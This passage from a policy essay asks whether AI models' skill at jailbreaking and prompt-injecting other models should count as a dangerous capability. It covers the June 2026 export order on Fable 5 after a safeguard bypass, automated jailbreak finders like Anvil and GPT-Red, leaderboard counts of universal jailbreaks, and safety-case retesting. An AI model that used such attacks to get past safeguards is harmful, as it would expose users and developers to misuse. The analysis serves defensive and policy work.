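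An attacker evaluation would instead fix the target and change the attacker. OpenAI came closest when it compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5, but that comparison measured the effect of special training. A developer would have to repeat it with successive general-purpose models to find out whether each is a better attacker than the last. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison of attackers from three companies. No framework makes release decisions depend on such results.

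### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government went well beyond any of these frameworks. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted defenders. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that the order explicitly avoided a licensing system.

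Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

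Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials on a call meant to be about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

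On Friday an official called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States, because export rules can treat giving them controlled technology as exporting it. It also included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it switched off both models for everyone.

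The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

### The government's grounds and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Officials gave their reasons to reporters instead, often anonymously. One told Axios that a company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought might take a few weeks. Another said that rival models were not a threat because they did not exceed the standard Mythos had set.

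FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a more serious charge, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. David Sacks, an administration adviser, gave a similar account in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

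Fears that people in China could use Mythos may also have contributed to the order, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic says the White House never raised this concern when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", because the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. The company argued that recalling products over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

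On the technical question, Anthropic has the better evidence. In its tests, even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent, but her reading matches Anthropic's test results. The claim about Mythos's full abilities needed an example of a task that the bypass unlocked and a weaker model could not do, but the officials quoted in these accounts gave none.

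It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source familiar with the calls told FOX Business that the company brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said it never refused to fix anything and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sources may be describing the same conversations, since a company that considers a flaw minor can seem dismissive to officials who consider it an emergency.

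The government had some reason to be cautious, because three days after a release nobody can be sure that a narrow bypass won't lead to a broader one. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass. No developer has shown that it can provide those. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it.

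Fable 5 was only the target in this dispute. The accounts credit Amazon's researchers with the bypass and do not mention an attacker model. Officials were concerned about what a jailbroken Fable 5 could do to ordinary software, not whether Fable 5 could jailbreak other models.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), on June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

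Lutnick set out the terms in a second letter. Reuters saw the letter and described it in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, published in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic no longer needed a licence. In return, it had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

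Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier flags harmless coding requests more often too. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave no uplift, the classifier inconveniences ordinary users and makes almost no difference to attackers.

Anthropic separately promised to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, for testing before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. None of these promises specifically includes testing whether a new model can attack other companies' safeguards, although government testers with early access could choose to test for this.

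Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on its draft framework for grading jailbreaks. The draft would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The framework doesn't grade the models that produce jailbreaks, but a good attacker model could raise some of the scores. For example, a technique that needs specialist knowledge scores low on how easy it is to obtain. If a public model could supply that knowledge, the technique would deserve a higher score, even if nobody had published it.

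The government also influenced OpenAI, which delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

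## Arguments for and against counting it as a dangerous capability

Some researchers already want developers to treat skill at attacking AI systems as a danger in itself. Panfilov and colleagues argue that companies must measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities, to limit how well the models work as attackers. They also recommend testing each model as an attacker before its release. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train frontier models not to serve as jailbreakers at all. Neither paper proposes a formal threshold like those in safety frameworks, but the case for one would need four premises:

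1. Stronger models breach safeguards that weaker attackers cannot.
2. Attackers have no equally good substitute for those models.
3. A breach unlocks serious harm.
4. Measuring or restricting the ability would reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.

Modest doubts about each of the four premises add up. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 41% sure that all of them are true. That level of confidence may justify a minor precaution, such as running a test, but probably not a major one, such as withholding a model.

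### Stronger attackers against strong safeguards

Recent evidence for the first premise comes from Anvil, the automated jailbreak finder that Anthropic built to meet its October goal. Anthropic announced in November that Anvil runs on Claude. A Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives some of the results. In one bounty on Anthropic's biology classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil matched or beat the best human submission in every comparison. It also got past cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 pairings of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In another test, it found its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

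But these comparisons are with people, and the premise covers weaker attackers of every kind, including weaker models. There is also some evidence that extra skill helps mainly against bad safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's tests, which compared attacks that experts assembled with attacks that a program assembled at random.

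| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts did best in the same fields where random search did best. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helps attackers exploit existing weak points more effectively but does not help them find new kinds of weakness. If a frontier attacker model helps in the same way, it will break weak safeguards faster but make little difference against strong ones.

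However, the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as those by Anvil and GPT-Red do. An attacker model's ability should matter most in such attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either, but AISI's experts had found one in six hours. Skilled attackers who can adapt therefore sometimes break safeguards that withstand a fixed list of attacks. It is less clear whether a frontier model provides that skill and a slightly older one does not. The study of agent swarms suggests this is the case for prompt injection. To find out whether it is also the case for jailbreaks of the best-protected systems, Anthropic would have to run Anvil with an older Claude as the attacker and publish the results.

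### The baseline for a substitute

Attackers often don't need a frontier model to carry out the attack, because open-weight models are only a few months behind and some targets are much easier to break than others. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a frontier model varied more than a hundredfold, and they warn that terrorists refused by one model could look for another that will help them. The counterargument is that some tasks are too hard for any of the easily broken models, and that an attacker who wants a particular company's emails can't switch to an easier target.

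How long that reply holds depends on the date of the tools used as the baseline. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes in full, use a fixed baseline. A harm is "net new" if people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with tools from around 2021 and no access to frontier AI.

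The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that six successive models each raise an attacker's success rate against a set of safeguards by five percentage points, and that open-weight models catch up before each new release. Each release then adds only five points over the best alternative at the time, but the sixth model is 30 points above the starting point. A developer with a ten-point threshold would never reach it using the moving baseline, even though the safeguards had become much less effective.

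The moving baseline is more useful for deciding whether to withhold one model, because attackers will use whatever else they have, while a fixed baseline is better for tracking how much protection the safeguards have lost overall. However, a literal 2021 baseline makes little sense for this ability, since hardly any chatbots with modern safeguards existed then.

### From a breach to serious harm

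Experts who have read the same report can disagree about whether a breach is harmful. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris described the bypass behind the June order as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. If she is right, a test that counted the bypass as a successful attack would have produced a false positive.

Jailbreaks may also weaken models most on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. Across five Claude models, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced scores by an average of 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Making a weapon takes a lot of reasoning over many steps, so a jailbroken model might be less useful to an attacker than it seems. Zhu and colleagues caution that five benchmarks are too few to be sure of this pattern. They advise developers not to assume any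 loss of ability in a safety case without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The capability gap between attacker and target raises a more basic difficulty. If Panfilov and colleagues are right, attackers do best against targets less capable than themselves, which are also the least useful to jailbreak. Someone with an unrestricted copy of a strong model has little reason to use it to jailbreak a weaker one, since the strong model could usually give a better answer itself.

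The ability to jailbreak other models is more dangerous in a public model that refuses to help with a weapon but agrees to attack an older model that could help. The public model's safeguards then block the direct request but not the indirect one. This supports Hagendorff and colleagues' proposal, because a model that reliably refused to write jailbreaks would block the indirect request too. It also suggests that developers should test whether a public model agrees to attack other models, as well as how well an unrestricted copy can attack them.

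Prompt injection can cause harm directly, for example by getting an office assistant to forward confidential files. The third premise is therefore much easier to defend for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

### What restrictions cost defenders

Companies use the same ability to find weaknesses before criminals do, so restricting it could leave AI systems less safe. With ordinary software, for example, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block red-teaming, penetration testing and bug-bounty work. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it is better able to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate. As Anthropic points out, legitimate and criminal work differ in who does it and with what permission. A classifier that reads only the text therefore cannot distinguish a prompt injection written for a bug bounty from one written for theft.

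Safeguards already hinder some safety research. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety training of a small open-weight model. They left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards, so their results can't show whether the repaired model responds safely to questions about biology, one of the fields where developers worry most about misuse.

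Restrictions on outsiders would also cut off a source of knowledge. Timm and colleagues built most of their attacks from ideas that researchers and hobbyists had shared publicly. Criminals can read the same material, but without it FAR.AI would have found it harder to show which companies' safeguards are weak.

Vetting is the usual answer. Anthropic lets some users access models without its classifiers' restrictions after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps information secure. OpenAI has given AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed. These arrangements work well for an institute with a security department, but a student or hobbyist might not pass, even though some of the best jailbreakers have no institutional affiliation. Vetting also lets developers choose who may test their products.

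Panfilov and colleagues advise controlling persuasive ability, but training it away could make a model worse at teaching, negotiating and giving advice, which all involve persuasion. The evidence for targeting persuasion is also thin, because it comes from a correlation with exam scores in subjects like psychology.

Measuring the ability is far easier than restricting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has reports on 78 models and covers nine areas of risk, but attacking other AI systems isn't one of them. Gray Swan has already run its test of safeguards against biological misuse on 54 models, so it has plenty of targets. To rank attackers, it would need to let each new model attack some of these targets under the same conditions.

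That would also have drawbacks. The targets' developers might have to give permission, and criminals could use a public ranking to choose a model. Gray Swan could avoid much of the second problem by sharing detailed results only with the companies concerned. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for measurement but doubtful for broad restrictions, at least until vetting works for independent researchers.

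### Four policies and one case

Suppose company A is about to release a new model. In an afternoon, it finds a universal jailbreak of company B's year-old model, which is still sold with its original safeguards. A week of attacks on A's own safeguards finds nothing. The right response for each company depends on the policy in force.

| Policy | What A does before release | What B does | Main drawback |
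|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for attacking AI safeguards | Adds protections or delays the release | Nothing | B's weak safeguards hold up A's product |
| Part of the cyber or manipulation category | Adds protections if the attack fits that category | Nothing | A jailbreak for help with biology may fit neither |
| Input to judging whether safeguards are adequate | Shows that its own safeguards withstand the new model | Retests its safeguards against the new model and fixes them | B and criminals may get the model on the same day |
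| No special treatment | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | B may first hear of the weakness from an attacker |

A separate threshold would make the problem hard to overlook, but whether developer A's model crossed it would depend on developer B's safeguards, which A doesn't control. If B fixed its safeguards just before the release, A's model could drop below the threshold without changing. B could also delay A's release by neglecting its own safeguards. Testing against a fixed set of targets would avoid both problems, although someone would have to replace the targets as they became easy.

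OpenAI's criteria show how a company might decide whether to create such a category. A jailbreak could plausibly lead to severe harm, and evaluators can measure an attacker's success, although judges make mistakes. The hardest criterion to meet is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Whether a jailbreak meets it depends on whether OpenAI would consider the breach itself, such as a broken classifier that B can fix, or what someone did with it, such as releasing a pathogen that nobody can recall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also reports that OpenAI's framework has no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before a release, and scores it 0% on that measure. The proposal for a new category would therefore probably have to come from outside the framework.

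Classifying the ability under cybersecurity or manipulation would require the least change to existing frameworks, because it roughly fits there under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current categories, if they cover it at all. But A's model could be unusually good at jailbreaking and still pass the safety tests for both categories if it were only ordinary at hacking and persuading people.

Treating the ability as an input to judging safeguards makes B responsible for the work, since only B can repair its model. Timm and colleagues similarly propose a minimum standard that requires developers to protect their models against known and easily found jailbreaks. For judging safeguards, it doesn't matter whether the attacks come from A's model, a person or a cheap program. However, this policy doesn't require A to tell B what it found. It handles the case best if A also warns B before the release,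 since A already has the information and a warning takes very little effort.

There is a reasonable case for doing nothing. Open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year on nearly every published estimate, so one of them can probably already do most of what B's older model can, and few people would then need to jailbreak B's model. But if B's customers use the model as an agent with access to their email or money, its age doesn't protect them, and the same attacker might be able to write prompt injections against it.

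### Safety cases and retesting

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues give an example in which the main threat comes from novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The hypothetical developer argues that its red-teamers are more competent than these novices on average and have at least as many resources. The time the red team needs to get past the safeguards is then a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need.

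A new public attacker model can undermine that argument as soon as it is released. If novices have the model and the red team tested without it, the two groups no longer have equal resources, and the red team's recorded times may overstate how long an attack now takes. The developer would have to give the red team the new model, repeat the tests and recalculate the risk, even though its own product hadn't changed.

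Clymer and colleagues' plan allows for this by having the developer keep testing after release and letting red-teamers search for new jailbreaks online or buy them on the black market. If the estimated risk is going to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took about three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a novice needs a long time to cause large-scale harm. The plan does not cover cases where someone could do the damage in a few days, and a month would be too long to respond.

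The simulation starts when a single jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. An attacker model is a more persistent problem, because after the developer patches one jailbreak, people who still have the model can use it to look for another. The developer would need to show that it can patch jailbreaks faster than those people can find them.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. The same reasoning applies to a closed model that complies with requests to attack. But retesting after every release would take a lot of work. Gray Swan lists reports on five new models dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, and a developer with several older products would have to test each one against all five. The developer could instead retest only when a new model clearly beats earlier attackers on a fixed set of targets.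 This is a good reason to measure models' ability to attack other systems even if nobody restricts it.

The retests should cover each type of harm separately, because robustness can rise in one and fall in another. In expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields they found about as many or more against Grok 4.5. Averages can also hide serious weaknesses. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks, but one kind of attack succeeded on 45.6% of requests in one narrow category. A developer therefore can't rely on last year's test of an older product, or assume that a newer version is at least as safe.

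### Who gets to prepare first

A developer that builds a strong attacker model can use it to improve its own products before anyone else knows what the attacker can do. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red before releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* that it keeps the attacker separate from its products so that the attacker's "malicious capabilities" stay out of the wrong hands while its own models become more robust.

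That is a sensible reason for not releasing GPT-Red, but it leaves other companies without the same preparation. Their products may stay vulnerable to attacks that OpenAI has already seen, and a criminal who fails against GPT-5.6 can try one of those products instead. This difference in preparation matters more when a developer releases a general-purpose model with similar skills, because everyone can then use the model for attacks when only its developer has had time to prepare.

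Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study this problem for ordinary software. They point out that safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not who should get it first. In their mathematical model, an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Each side's AI determines that side's chance of completing most of these steps in a given round.

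As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an old AI model gives either side a 25% chance of completing a step in each round and a new one gives it 50%. Shipping a finished patch always takes one round. The average times would be:

| Who has the new model | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 rounds | 13 rounds |
| Everyone | 4 rounds | 7 rounds |
| Only the defender | 8 rounds | 7 rounds |

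The defender finishes first only when it gets the new model before the attacker. Landolt and colleagues reach the same general conclusion using estimates based on real software flaws and AI models, though the estimates of AI ability came from a panel of language models. They still find that early release to defenders is best after counting what the developer loses by delaying.

Defenders may need a shorter head start for AI safeguards than for ordinary software, because a company that runs its own chatbot can update a classifier for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. Company B might need only a few days with A's model, or just a list of the attacks that worked. Either would require A to share something valuable with a competitor, unless a government tester with access to both models acted as a go-between. A head start would help much less with open-weight models,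 because their developers can release a safer version but cannot update copies people have already downloaded.
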